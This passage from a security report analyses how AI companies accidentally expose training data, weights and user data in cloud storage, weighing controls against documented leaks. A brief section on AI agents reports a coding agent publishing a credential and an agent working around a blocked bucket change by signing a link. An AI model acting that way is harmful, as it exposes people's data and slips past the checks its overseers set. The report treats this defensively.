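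Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) introduced ready-made sets of permissions, such as Read-Only, which should make it easier to create a token with narrow access. Full Access is also an option, so a hurried user can still grant more access than necessary. For automated releases, Hugging Face's Enterprise plans offer service accounts, which belong to the organization rather than an employee.

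If a token leaks, an administrator on one of those plans can revoke it by submitting its value, and a secret scanner can do this automatically. This revocation only blocks the token's access to the administrator's organization. Anyone who has the token's value can also send Hugging Face a separate request that disables it everywhere.

Other platforms have similar controls. GitHub's *Restricting repository visibility changes in your organization* explains how to let only an organization's owners make private repositories public. Weights & Biases lets a company force new projects to be private and turn off public sharing of reports from private projects. Turning off sharing also disables existing links.

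### The wrong file in the right account

A publishing account can't prevent someone from releasing the wrong file through it. If the team in the example lists the larger model's weights by mistake and the reviewer approves them, the remaining steps will all succeed. The copy will match its hash, the scanner will find no keys, and the outside test will confirm that anyone can download the file.

A check against the expected size would catch that mistake. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, should take up about 14 gigabytes, not 140. But an earlier version of the same model, perhaps from before its safety training, would be the expected size. To catch that, the company needs a record of which checkpoints it may release, preferably written when training ends rather than on the day of the release. The program can then compare each file's hash with the record.

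The reviewer also has to understand what the files are. Someone who approves ten lists a week may look only at the file names, and it is hard to tell what a file contains from "final" or "v2" in its name. Deleting a published file stops new downloads but doesn't remove the copies people already have. A waiting period between the final review and publication gives the team time to notice a mistake but delays the release.

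### Copies, delays and workarounds

This procedure takes a lot of storage and time for large datasets. A 50-terabyte dataset takes up 150 terabytes while the original, the staged copy and the public copy all exist. At one gigabyte a second, each copy takes about 14 hours to make, so the two copies add more than a day. The company can delete the staged copy after the release, and for an update it only has to copy the files that changed.

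Publishing on a hub has storage costs too. Hugging Face's Team plan includes 12 terabytes of public storage plus one terabyte per user, so a team of 20 gets 32 terabytes. To publish the 50-terabyte dataset, the team would have to buy extra storage or move to the Enterprise plan, which includes 200 terabytes plus one per user.

Delay is probably the greater danger, because it encourages people to avoid the procedure. A researcher with a conference deadline may have to wait two days for approval, but can create a signed link in a minute or upload the model from a personal account. The company can block some of these workarounds by refusing account keys and signed links on research storage, but it also has to make the approved route reasonably fast. For example, it could let corrections to the instructions go through after an automatic scan and reserve human review for weights and data.

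Files shared privately with partners need a separate storage account, with short-lived links or named logins. Otherwise, if a university needs a private dataset and the company has no quick way to provide it, an employee may put the files in the publishing account under an obscure name and hope that nobody else finds them.

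## Testing the controls against known exposures

Six documented exposures at AI companies allow a rough test of the five controls. In each case, a given control could have prevented the leak, limited what strangers could reach, shortened the exposure, or had no effect. These judgments favor the controls because they assume that the company had turned the control on for the system that leaked.

### Microsoft's link, then and now

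The signed link that Microsoft's AI researchers posted on GitHub worked from July 2020 to June 2023. Some of the controls that would stop such a link today did not exist then.

| Control | Available from | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage account for public files | Before the link | Strangers reach only the public models but can still overwrite them |
| Stored access policy | 2017 or earlier | None, because it doesn't work with an account SAS |
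| User delegation link | 2019, in preview | A link of this type opens one container for at most a week |
| Public access block | July 2020 | None |
| Refusal of account keys | May 2021 | Stops the link |
| Expiration policy that only logs | 2023 or earlier | Can record each use, but the link keeps working |
| Expiration policy that blocks | Around the end of July 2025 | Refuses the link |
| Link limited to a folder | April 2026 | A link of this type opens only the models, for at most a week |

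The date for stored access policies comes from Microsoft's *Manage stored access policies for storage accounts from within the Azure portal* (2017), which announced that they could be managed on Azure's website. User delegation links were new when the researchers posted their link, as Microsoft had introduced them the year before in *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage Blobs*.

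The Block action for SAS expiry became generally available in July 2025, two years too late. Devicebase's *Live Resize for Premium SSD v2 and Ultra NVMe Disks* and jkleecloud's *Azure Snippets w/c 28/07/2025* (2025) both list the release. Until then, an administrator could set a maximum lifetime, but a signer could exceed it by writing a later expiry date into the link.

The effect of the Block action also depends on the limit the administrator chooses. A seven-day limit would have refused both the original link and the renewed one. A two-year limit would probably have refused only the renewed link, because the original was due to expire less than 15 months after it appeared on GitHub. The exposure would then have ended in October 2021.

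Of the controls that existed at the time, turning off account keys would have had the largest effect on the link itself. The exposure lasted 1,069 days from the day the link appeared on GitHub. If Microsoft had turned off account keys for that storage account on 7 May 2021, when the setting became generally available, the exposure would have lasted 291 days, or 73% less.

The storage account's name, which Wiz published as robustnessws4285631339, looks like one that Azure Machine Learning generates for a workspace. If so, the workspace probably relied on an account key, and turning off keys in 2021 could have cut the researchers off from their own data. An administrator who didn't know about the link would have had little reason to accept that disruption.

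A separate storage account for the models would have been simpler, and the team could have set one up before posting the link. The team would also have needed to make the link read-only, since strangers could otherwise have overwritten the models.

An ordinary public container would have been safer than the signed link used at Microsoft. It would have given read-only access to one container, and an administrator could have seen that it was public. Blocking public access without offering another way to publish may push people toward signed links, which can expose much more. There is no evidence that such a block led to the use of the link at Microsoft.

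### Open storage at 302.ai and WotNot

302.ai resells access to other companies' AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The files Cybernews found in 302.ai's Azure storage were therefore mostly users' data, not training material. According to Tech Times UK, the 17.6 million files totaled 22.72 terabytes, including nearly 9 terabytes of images, 7.7 of videos and 5.6 of audio.

The 144,000 chat logs were less than 1% of the files but probably the most sensitive. Some contained users' home addresses and dates of birth, and others came from the customer-support chatbot of a company that makes sex dolls. Another 26,000 ZIP files held conversation summaries, prompts and documents users had attached.

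Cybernews thought the exposure was probably an accident but could not be certain how it happened. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai. It is not clear how long they had been open, and 302.ai does not appear to have publicly explained the cause.

The most likely cause is a container that allowed anonymous access. In that case, Azure's public access block would have prevented the exposure. New storage accounts have had the block by default since late 2023, so either this account was older, its subscription had opted out, or someone had removed the block.

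Someone may have removed the block for a sensible reason. A service that generates images and videos has to deliver them to its users, and the easiest way is to give each file a public web address. With the block on, 302.ai would have needed another method, such as a short-lived signed link for each file. Refusing signed links could therefore have made this exposure more likely, by leaving public access as the easy option.

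Two smaller changes would have limited the damage. Keeping the chat logs and ZIP files in a separate, private storage account would have protected users' conversations, though their images and videos would still have been exposed. Using Azure's lower level of public access would have prevented strangers from listing the files. Cybernews was able to count them, so the container probably used the higher level.

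WotNot's case is clearer because the company explained it. The Indian start-up offers a tool for building chatbots, and its customers' files were in a Google Cloud bucket that anyone could read. SC Media's *Over 346K files exposed by WotNot’s misconfigured cloud database* reports 346,381 files, including passports, medical records and résumés. In a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*, WotNot said it had changed the bucket's policies for a specific use case and failed to check properly who could then reach the files.

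Google's public access prevention would have stopped this mistake if WotNot had enforced it across the organization. Google would have rejected the change, and the engineer would have had to serve that use case another way or ask for an exemption. The setting is off by default, so WotNot would have had to turn it on beforehand.

Posture management could have shortened the exposure considerably. Cybernews found the bucket in late August 2024, and WotNot closed it in November, so it was open for at least two months. A check after the change that made the bucket public could have raised an alert within minutes. But it is unclear when Cybernews first told WotNot, and if the company had known since August, a faster alert might not have led to a faster fix.

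WotNot also said that it gives its enterprise customers private instances, separate from the storage others use, so their files were presumably not in the open bucket. This shows the same benefit of keeping data apart as a publishing account does, although it isn't one, since WotNot never meant the bucket to be public.

### Open databases at DeepSeek and Veritone

In January 2025, Wiz looked for security weaknesses at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models. It checked about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses for open ports, the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections. Two unusual open ports led to a ClickHouse database that anyone could query without a password.

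The database contained more than a million log entries, with users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems in plain text. A stranger could also have changed or deleted the data, and perhaps read other files on the server. Wiz listed the contents but avoided more intrusive queries. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported the exposure.

Wiz announced the exposure on 29 January (Fortune, 2025), and the oldest log entry dated from 6 January. Strangers could therefore have read the log entries for at most a little over three weeks. The database could have been open for longer if DeepSeek regularly deleted old logs. DeepSeek has made no known statement about the cause.

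Public access blocks and limits on signed links apply to object storage, so they would have made no difference to DeepSeek's exposure. A secret scanner could have found the keys in the logs, and DeepSeek could then have replaced them and stopped logging keys. That would have limited the damage, but the chats would still have been exposed.

Posture management could have shortened the exposure if DeepSeek's server was in a monitored cloud account and the software had a rule for open database ports. A company that runs its own servers would need to scan its addresses from the internet, much as Wiz did. Wiz found the database within minutes, so a daily scan should have found it quickly. A password or a private network would have prevented the exposure.

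A similar exposure at Veritone, an AI company that works for the US government, did involve training data. Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024) reported that Veritone had left two databases open on servers in Microsoft's government cloud. The databases held about 1.6 billion documents, including AI training data, employees' credentials and data from federal agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security. The security company UpGuard found them in the week of 23 March 2024, and Veritone closed them by 30 March. Nobody has established how long they had been open.

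The verdicts for Veritone are the same as for DeepSeek, except that the case for posture management is slightly stronger because the servers were on a major cloud. At an AI developer, public access blocks are meant to prevent a bucket of the company's own training data or unreleased weights from being accidentally made public. Veritone is the closest well-documented case to that accident, but even there a block on public buckets would not have helped.

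### Anthropic's source code and drafts

Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code when it published version 2.1.88 on 30 March 2026, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The package included a source map, a file that programmers use to trace finished code back to the original. Developers normally remove source maps from public releases because the maps can reveal private code. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file and announced it on X.

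Anthropic blamed human error and removed the package promptly, but GitHub users had already made more than 40,000 copies. A faster response would have achieved little unless it had come before Shou's post.

Reports differ on how outsiders got from the source map to the code. *Inside Claude Code* describes the source map as a key for decoding the published program. Nolan reported that Anthropic had apparently uploaded the original code to npm. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the source map pointed to a ZIP archive in Anthropic's cloud storage that contained all the code.

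If the code was in the package, none of the five controls would have stopped the exposure, because npm exists to distribute packages to the public. If the code was in the archive, strangers must have been able to read it there, and a public access block on that storage could have stopped the link from working even after the faulty package came out. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention the archive, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company had left a bucket open.

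In either case, checking the release against an approved list of files would have worked. A program could do this and stop the release if the package contained anything else. The February 2025 leak of the same tool's code was a good reason to add such a check. Anthropic said afterwards that it was introducing measures to prevent another leak, but did not describe them.

The nearly 3,000 website files that Anthropic exposed earlier in March 2026 were in an outside company's content management system. Nolan reported that Anthropic secured the system after Fortune told it about the problem on 26 March. It isn't clear how long the files had been accessible. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system and described the files as early drafts that didn't involve customer data, AI systems or its core infrastructure.

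None of the cloud providers' controls cover a system like that. Keeping drafts in a private system until publication, as in a separate publishing account, would have prevented the exposure. This would mean more work for writers and designers, who usually prepare pages in the same system that publishes them. Making new uploads private by default would have been easier for them, if the system allowed it.

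### The results

The table gives the likely effect of each control if the company had been using it properly. The last column covers any separate place for public files.

| Exposure | Public access block | Refusing or limiting signed links | Secret scanning | Posture management | Publishing account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Misses | Shortens with the settings of the time, prevents with today's | Shortens if someone acts on the alert | Misses | Limits |
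| WotNot, 2024 | Prevents | Misses | Misses | Shortens | Limits |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Misses | Misses | Might limit | Shortens if it covers the server | Misses |
| Anthropic's drafts, 2026 | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Prevents if drafts stay elsewhere |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Misses the package, might protect the archive | Probably misses | Misses | Probably misses | Misses |
| 302.ai, 2026 | Probably prevents | Misses | Misses | Shortens | Limits |

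In Microsoft's case, posture management could only have warned that the storage account accepted account keys. Storage accounts accepted keys by default, so the same warning would have applied to many others.

Secret scanning would have missed both open buckets because nobody needed a credential to read them. A scanner could have found any keys that users pasted into their chats with 302.ai's models, but the chats would still have been public. Anthropic said the Claude Code release exposed no credentials, so a scanner would have had nothing to find.

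A publishing account would have limited WotNot's exposure only if the company had copied the files needed for the special use case into a separate bucket before making that bucket public. If the use case needed every customer's files, separating them would not have reduced the exposure.

The entry for Claude Code under signed links is uncertain because Axios didn't say what kind of link led to the archive. If it was a signed link, refusing such links would have stopped strangers from downloading the code that way. Posture management could have helped only if the archive was in a public bucket. Even then, an alert within half an hour might have been too late, because outsiders copied the code very quickly.

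No single control clearly prevents more than two of the six exposures, and the two strongest preventive controls work on different ones. Using all five controls properly, with today's settings, would probably have prevented the exposures at Microsoft, WotNot and 302.ai, and could have shortened the one at DeepSeek. The two at Anthropic depended more on how staff prepared material for release than on the company's cloud storage settings.

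### Cases that nobody reported

Outsiders brought all six exposures to light. Wiz found two, Cybernews found two, a security researcher spotted the source map, and Fortune alerted Anthropic to the drafts. A company that quickly finds and closes its own open bucket has little reason to announce it. The sample therefore leaves out most successes of posture management and secret scanning, and probably makes both look less useful than they are.

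The sample also reflects where outsiders look. Security companies scan the internet for open buckets and databases because they can do so cheaply and at scale, but they have little chance of finding a signed link that an employee emailed to the wrong person. Six cases are also too few to show how common each kind of accident is. None of them involved a leaked key, although Together AI's leak of customer prompts in November 2026 began with one. Secret scanning would look better in a sample with more such cases.

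Broader searches, such as Ayrey's search of Hugging Face datasets, find far more exposures than the news reports. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* described how a security researcher found thousands of machine learning tools open to the internet, some of them at large technology companies. The exposed data could include training datasets and models. The lack of a famous case involving a public storage bucket of model weights is therefore weak evidence that such buckets are rare.

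Finding one exposure can also lead to the discovery of many others. After a researcher found that the app Chat & Ask AI had left users' messages exposed, he tested 200 iPhone apps for the same weakness and found it in 103, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. The company behind Chat & Ask AI fixed the error within hours of his report in January 2026, but the messages may have been exposed for a long time before that.

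### What hindsight assumes

The table assumes that each control covered the system that leaked, but mistakes may be most common where the controls are missing. Suppose a company has turned on the public access block in 90% of its cloud accounts, and the other 10% are old research accounts that produce half of its mistaken public permissions. The block then covers only half of the mistakes. If administrators exempt one in five of those cases because someone needs to share a file, the block prevents only 40% of all the mistakes.

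WotNot's bucket was made public for a particular purpose, and 302.ai may have opened its storage to deliver images. Both companies might therefore have requested an exemption from the block and ended up with the same exposure. They might instead have switched to signed links, which would have been safer only if the links gave narrow access and expired quickly.

Controls can also fail when they are on. Microsoft's secret scanner and Anthropic's release safeguards are the only relevant controls that these companies have said were running, and the data leaked in both cases. Both examples are failures partly because successful controls rarely make the news, but they are still a good reason to treat "prevents" in the table as the best case.

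The estimates of time saved are even weaker. Only the Microsoft case has known start and end dates, and those are for the link, not the private backups. The date the data first became public is unknown for WotNot, DeepSeek, 302.ai and Anthropic's drafts, so a daily scan might have shortened one of those exposures by a day or by several years.

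## How the controls hold up in AI research environments

A public access block works the same way on a model checkpoint as on a spreadsheet. The harder task in research is keeping data where the controls apply. Researchers copy datasets to wherever processors are available, share them with outside partners and set up new storage to meet a deadline, and each of these can take the data outside the company's rules.

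### A perfect block on 95% of accounts

A hypothetical company has 1,000 cloud accounts, 950 of them covered by a public access block that never fails. In any account without the block, staff have a 2% chance per year of making a private bucket public by mistake.

expected exposures per year = accounts without the block × chance of a mistake in each

Without the block, the company would expect 20 exposures a year. With the block on 950 accounts, it expects 50 × 0.02 = 1. All the remaining risk is in the 50 accounts without the block, so improving the block can't reduce it.

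The reduction is 95% if mistakes are equally likely in every account, but smaller if the 50 uncovered accounts belong to researchers who share data constantly.

Coverage also changes as the company grows. The table shows how many accounts would lack the block if the company added 300 accounts a year and nobody extended the block to those that start without it.

| New accounts | Today | After one year | After two years |
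|---|---|---|---|
| All start with the block | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,300 (4%) | 50 of 1,600 (3%) |
| Half start without it | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 200 of 1,300 (15%) | 350 of 1,600 (22%) |
| All start without it | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 350 of 1,300 (27%) | 650 of 1,600 (41%) |

In the last case, the company would expect 13 exposures a year by the end of the second year, even though the block still never fails. If the security team instead found each new account and added the block 60 days after it was created, only about 49 new accounts would lack it at any time.

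New accounts in an AWS organization inherit its block on public access, so accounts that start without it are mostly ones the security team didn't set up, such as a researcher's personal account used for a project or the accounts of a newly acquired company.

Microsoft's experience shows how hard full coverage is at a large company. According to Russinovich in *Building security that lasts*, its Secure Future Initiative, a companywide security program that began in November 2023, covers 1.2 million Azure subscriptions. By November 2025, Microsoft was centrally tracking more than 98% of its production infrastructure. If the same share applied to subscriptions, up to 24,000 would be untracked. The 98% figure covers only production systems, so it may leave out research storage like the account behind the 38-terabyte exposure.

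Microsoft finds new software assets much faster than the 60 days in the example. It adds about 80% of its code repositories and build systems to an inventory when someone creates them, and the rest within 24 hours. Even so, Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) predicted that many of its security standards would never reach 100% compliance, because the amount of work keeps changing.

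### Rented processors and other clouds

An organization policy applies only to one provider's cloud. A company with data on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud needs three separate blocks.

Many developers also rent processors from smaller companies that specialize in AI computing. When researchers copy a dataset to one of these providers, the S3 block, bucket policy and access logs don't cover the copy. Its safety then depends on the provider's settings, and it stays there until someone deletes it. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much training data developers keep this way or how often it becomes public.

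Even inside AWS, the S3 block doesn't cover machine images. Researchers can save a machine's disk as an image to start identical machines later, and the image includes any data or keys left on the disk. AWS has a separate block on public images, which it turned on in October 2023 for new accounts and for accounts with no public images at the time. Piper, in *Setting secure defaults on AWS and avoiding misconfigurations*, recommends preventing staff from turning it off.

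Piper also describes a way to protect databases, which S3's block doesn't cover. Each account gets a private network with no public addresses, and a dedicated network account manages all connections to the internet. A service control policy stops the other accounts from making their own connections. If a researcher then starts a database without a password, colleagues may be able to read it, but strangers can't reach it. This setup wouldn't protect a machine rented from another provider.

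### Contractors and acquired companies

Some AI data is stored in other companies' accounts. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported a security breach at Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach may have revealed how leading models are trained. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

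Attackers caused the breach using a malicious version of an open-source library. But a wrong setting at a contractor could expose the same kind of material by accident, and the developers' own public access blocks couldn't prevent that.

A developer can reduce this risk by having contractors work in an account that the developer controls. Microsoft has created separate tenants, which are self-contained directories of Microsoft logins with their own rules, for testing, demonstrations and work with partners. These tenants have strict access controls. This is less convenient for contractors, since one with five clients would need five sets of logins. It also doesn't necessarily stop their staff from downloading files.

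Acquired companies come with their own cloud accounts and old exceptions. Microsoft's program aims to bring acquired and employee-created tenants up to its security baseline. It has good reason to do so, because the hackers who breached Microsoft in 2023 had compromised an engineer from a company it had acquired, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

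When Microsoft launched the program, it promised to apply 99 baseline controls to its internal tenants automatically. The Stack's *Microsoft vows dramatic software security overhaul* took this as an admission that Microsoft hadn't yet done so.

Moving acquired accounts into the buyer's organization on the first day would apply the public access block immediately, but it could also break websites and downloads. On AWS, the buyer can first put the accounts in a temporary organizational unit without the organization-level block and turn on only the two account settings that reject new public permissions. Existing public buckets then keep working while staff check them, but nobody can make another bucket public. The temporary unit needs a closing date so that accounts don't stay there indefinitely without the organization-level block.

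### Many copies of the same model

A 60-day training run that saves a checkpoint every two hours produces 720 checkpoints. If the team keeps every tenth one and copies those to a second cloud and to a cluster for testing, it has 216 stored checkpoints. If each were in a different place with a 0.1% chance of exposure per year, the chance that at least one became public would be

1 − 0.999²¹⁶ ≈ 19%

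If the same files were in three buckets, each with a 0.1% chance of being exposed, the chance of the files being exposed would be about 0.3%. The number of storage locations therefore matters far more than the number of checkpoints. A company can keep many checkpoints fairly safely if it limits where people put them.

Research notes, experiment logs and internal documents are harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the research organization RAND, says the techniques behind AI progress are spread across source code, documents, messages and experimental systems. RAND considers them much harder to contain than a model's weights, which a company can isolate in one file, centralize and secure. The workstation backups in Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure were scattered material of this kind.

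Public access blocks and limits on links work equally well on a kilobyte and a petabyte because they never read the files. Secret scanners have to read the files, so they take longer on larger datasets. At one gigabyte a second, a single scanner would need almost 12 days for a petabyte, while 100 scanners in parallel would need just under three hours. Scanning at that scale is practical for a dataset that a company is about to publish, but not for every temporary copy.

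### Exceptions that nobody removes

Some tools don't work under strict rules. On Microsoft's support forum, Demougin (2025) asked about storage for programs on Azure Functions, a service for running small programs. The programs used Azure Files, which needed an account key in that setup. A Microsoft employee advised exempting all storage accounts tied to such programs. That exemption would also cover storage accounts created later, and would remain even if Azure Files stopped needing the key.

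Exceptions build up quickly when nobody removes them. If a company grants four a month and each is needed for three months, only 12 are needed at any time. If it never removes any, it will have 144 after three years, of which 132 are no longer needed. Any of those 132 could let someone make private data public.

An expiry date doesn't help if people renew without taking it seriously, as someone did when they renewed the Microsoft researchers' link until 2051. When an expired exception breaks a download, the quickest fix is to renew the exception for as long as the system allows. A company can make this less likely by warning the exception's owner two weeks before it expires and refusing any renewal longer than the original period.

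Russinovich, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for Azure, describes a related problem from early in the Secure Future Initiative. Teams fixed their settings and met their targets, but similar misconfigurations began to reappear in new projects. Some of the fixes had no clear owner and were not enforced automatically.

Microsoft blocked new applications from using pinned certificates, an outdated practice in which a program accepts only one particular certificate as proof of another system's identity. This causes problems when that certificate has to change. Microsoft put existing applications on a temporary list so they would keep working, and removed each one once it had switched to another method. The same approach would suit account keys, since the list of exempt storage accounts could then only shrink.

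Russinovich also recommends measuring how often settings revert and how quickly fixes are reversed. For storage, a company could count how many buckets lose their public access block each month. By February 2025, Microsoft's gains in login security had held for months, but Russinovich gives no comparable result for storage.

### AI agents that change settings

AI agents now write the code that sets up storage, and they handle the credentials it needs. In the Together AI leak, a coding agent published a credential. Nobody seems to have measured whether agents expose data more or less often than people do. The closest figures count services that are already exposed, regardless of whether an agent or a person set them up. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a scan that found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login.

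The number of changes may matter more than the error rate. If 100 researchers each make five storage changes a week for 50 weeks, they make 25,000 changes a year. If one change in 5,000 exposes private data, they cause five exposures a year. Agents that made ten times as many changes would need an error rate one-tenth as high to cause no more exposures. Reviewers would also have ten times as many changes to check.

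Organization policies hold up well here because the cloud provider applies them to every request, whether a person or an agent sends it. If an agent tries to fix a failed download by making a bucket public, the policy blocks the change. The agent may then try another method its permissions allow, such as signing a link. It should therefore have its own role, without permission to read account keys, request user delegation keys or change public access settings. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) recommends managed identities for companies' AI agents, which would let an agent log in without a stored key that it could publish by mistake.

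Agents can also find mistakes. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, settings, logins and network connections together to find combinations of weaknesses that separate checks would miss, such as a login with excessive access to a service reachable from the wrong network. Microsoft's engineers have confirmed more than 90% of its findings, and a review that used to take weeks now takes hours.

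That precision is higher than most secret scanners achieve, and it should make reviewers more willing to trust the alerts. But Microsoft tested its own system and didn't say how many problems it missed. The system is also internal to Microsoft, so other companies can't buy it.

### What developers disclose

Microsoft publishes unusually detailed figures about its own security. The table compares several that relate to accidental exposure, taken from its 2024 report, its November 2025 summary and *Securing our future* (2025 and 2026).

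| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive or unused tenants removed | 5.75 million by September 2024 | 6.3 million by April 2025, then another 560,000 by November |
| Production infrastructure tracked centrally | 97% in April 2025 | More than 98% in November 2025 |
| Credentials isolated within their own security boundary | About 94% in April 2025 | 98.7% in July 2026 |
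| Resources with public access turned off | "Thousands" in November 2025 | More than 732,000 in July 2026 |

Removing millions of tenants is probably the best evidence that the program has reduced risk, because a deleted tenant can't expose anything. It also shows how much forgotten infrastructure a large company can accumulate.

The last row is harder to interpret. The reports discuss it alongside network isolation, so "public access" probably means a resource accepts connections from the internet, not that anyone can read it without logging in. Blocking those connections would be stronger than blocking anonymous access, since it would also stop strangers from using a leaked link or key. But Microsoft's summary doesn't give the number of storage accounts among the 732,000 resources or how many others remain open. It also omits the number of storage accounts that still accept account keys,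 which would be the most useful figure for judging the risk of another exposure like the one in 2023.

Microsoft also gives a figure of about 99.5% for its handling of secrets detected in code and settings. This appears to count only secrets that its scanners found, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

Microsoft listed 28 objectives for the initiative in November 2025. By July 2026, only three had reached their targets and another three were close.

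OpenAI has disclosed less about storage. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it said that outsiders use its most capable models through an API, which returns the model's answers, so that the weights and source code remain under control. This limits how many outsiders need a copy of the weights, but the statement doesn't show how many copies exist inside the company or what would happen if an employee put one in the wrong storage bucket.

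### What RAND and the European Union ask for

The best-known guidance on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It is mainly about theft and defines five security levels for defending against increasingly capable attackers. According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*, the report covers weights in five settings: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and installation on other organizations' machines. Its recommendations for the highest level cover storage, transport, monitoring and access.

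The RAND report also addresses two causes of accidental exposure. According to *Picking AI's brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, these are incorrect configuration that gives unintended access and extra copies of weights that nobody monitors properly. RAND treats both as openings for attackers, though they can exist long before an attacker notices them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about storage. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, several of which would help against accidental exposure.

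| Measure | Likely effect on accidental exposure |
|---|---|
| Keep a registry of every device and location that stores the weights | Shows the company which copies its controls don't cover |
| Send an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Can catch a copy to a personal laptop |
| Encrypt stored weights | Little, if the storage service decrypts files for anyone with a valid link |
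| Check at least every six months who and what can access the weights | Removes forgotten access, though possibly months late |

The registry is the most useful of these because it addresses the coverage problem. A company that knows where all the copies of its weights are can check whether each location has a public access block. Keeping the registry accurate would be difficult in a research team that makes new copies every day, unless the program that copies the weights also updates the registry.

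The code allows other measures if they achieve the same objectives, and companies can introduce them in stages as their models become more capable. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the obligations it covers. A developer doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

The more important gap is in the code's coverage of training data. Its only security measure for that data is to check for signs of tampering, which protects the model from sabotage but doesn't keep the data private. A developer could follow all of the code's measures for storing model weights and still leave a training dataset in a public bucket.

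### Strict rules and workarounds

Strict defaults protect data even when a researcher is in a hurry or has never heard of signed links. They also make exceptions visible, because people have to ask for them. Piper accepts that organization-wide rules can interrupt legitimate work, but argues that the security benefit justifies checking for such work beforehand and changing how some teams operate.

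The objection is that people who can't get their work done will find another way. Microsoft concluded from its own program that developers tend to work around security requirements that reduce their productivity. Russinovich warns that teams will get around controls that are too burdensome. A researcher who can't share a dataset through the company's storage might use a personal cloud account, where the company can't block public access, check logs or remove the files.

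Both arguments are plausible, and the better policy depends on how many people bypass the rule. Suppose a strict rule blocks 1,000 attempts a year to share files publicly, 20 of which would have exposed private data. Suppose also that sharing through a personal account exposes private data one time in ten.

| Refused attempts that move to personal accounts | Exposures per year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 |
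| 20% | 20 |
| 40% | 40 |

In this example, the rule reduces exposures only if fewer than one in five of the refused attempts move to personal accounts. The rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Exposures in personal accounts would probably also last longer, since the company's software can't detect them.

A company can limit workarounds by making the approved method quick. Microsoft uses the term "paved path" for tools and standard procedures that are both secure and convenient. For example, it built a system that lets employees create tenants for experiments with secure settings and a fixed lifetime. For AI researchers, the equivalent would be a storage account for experiments that is ready within minutes.

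Strictness is easiest to justify for public access blocks. Few researchers need to make a bucket public if the company has a publishing account, so the block causes little inconvenience. Refusing account keys disrupts research teams more because their tools often depend on those keys, so that rule is better introduced gradually.

Security teams also need to know how researchers share files. After the 38-terabyte exposure, Wiz recommended that security teams get more insight into AI research teams' work and collaborate closely with them. Microsoft surveys its engineers about security and uses the results as an early sign of whether staff will follow a control or bypass it. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* reports that sentiment has improved by nine points since early 2024. Engineers may be more willing to admit to a workaround in a survey than to report it to the security team, though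 a favorable survey doesn't prove that nobody uses a personal account.
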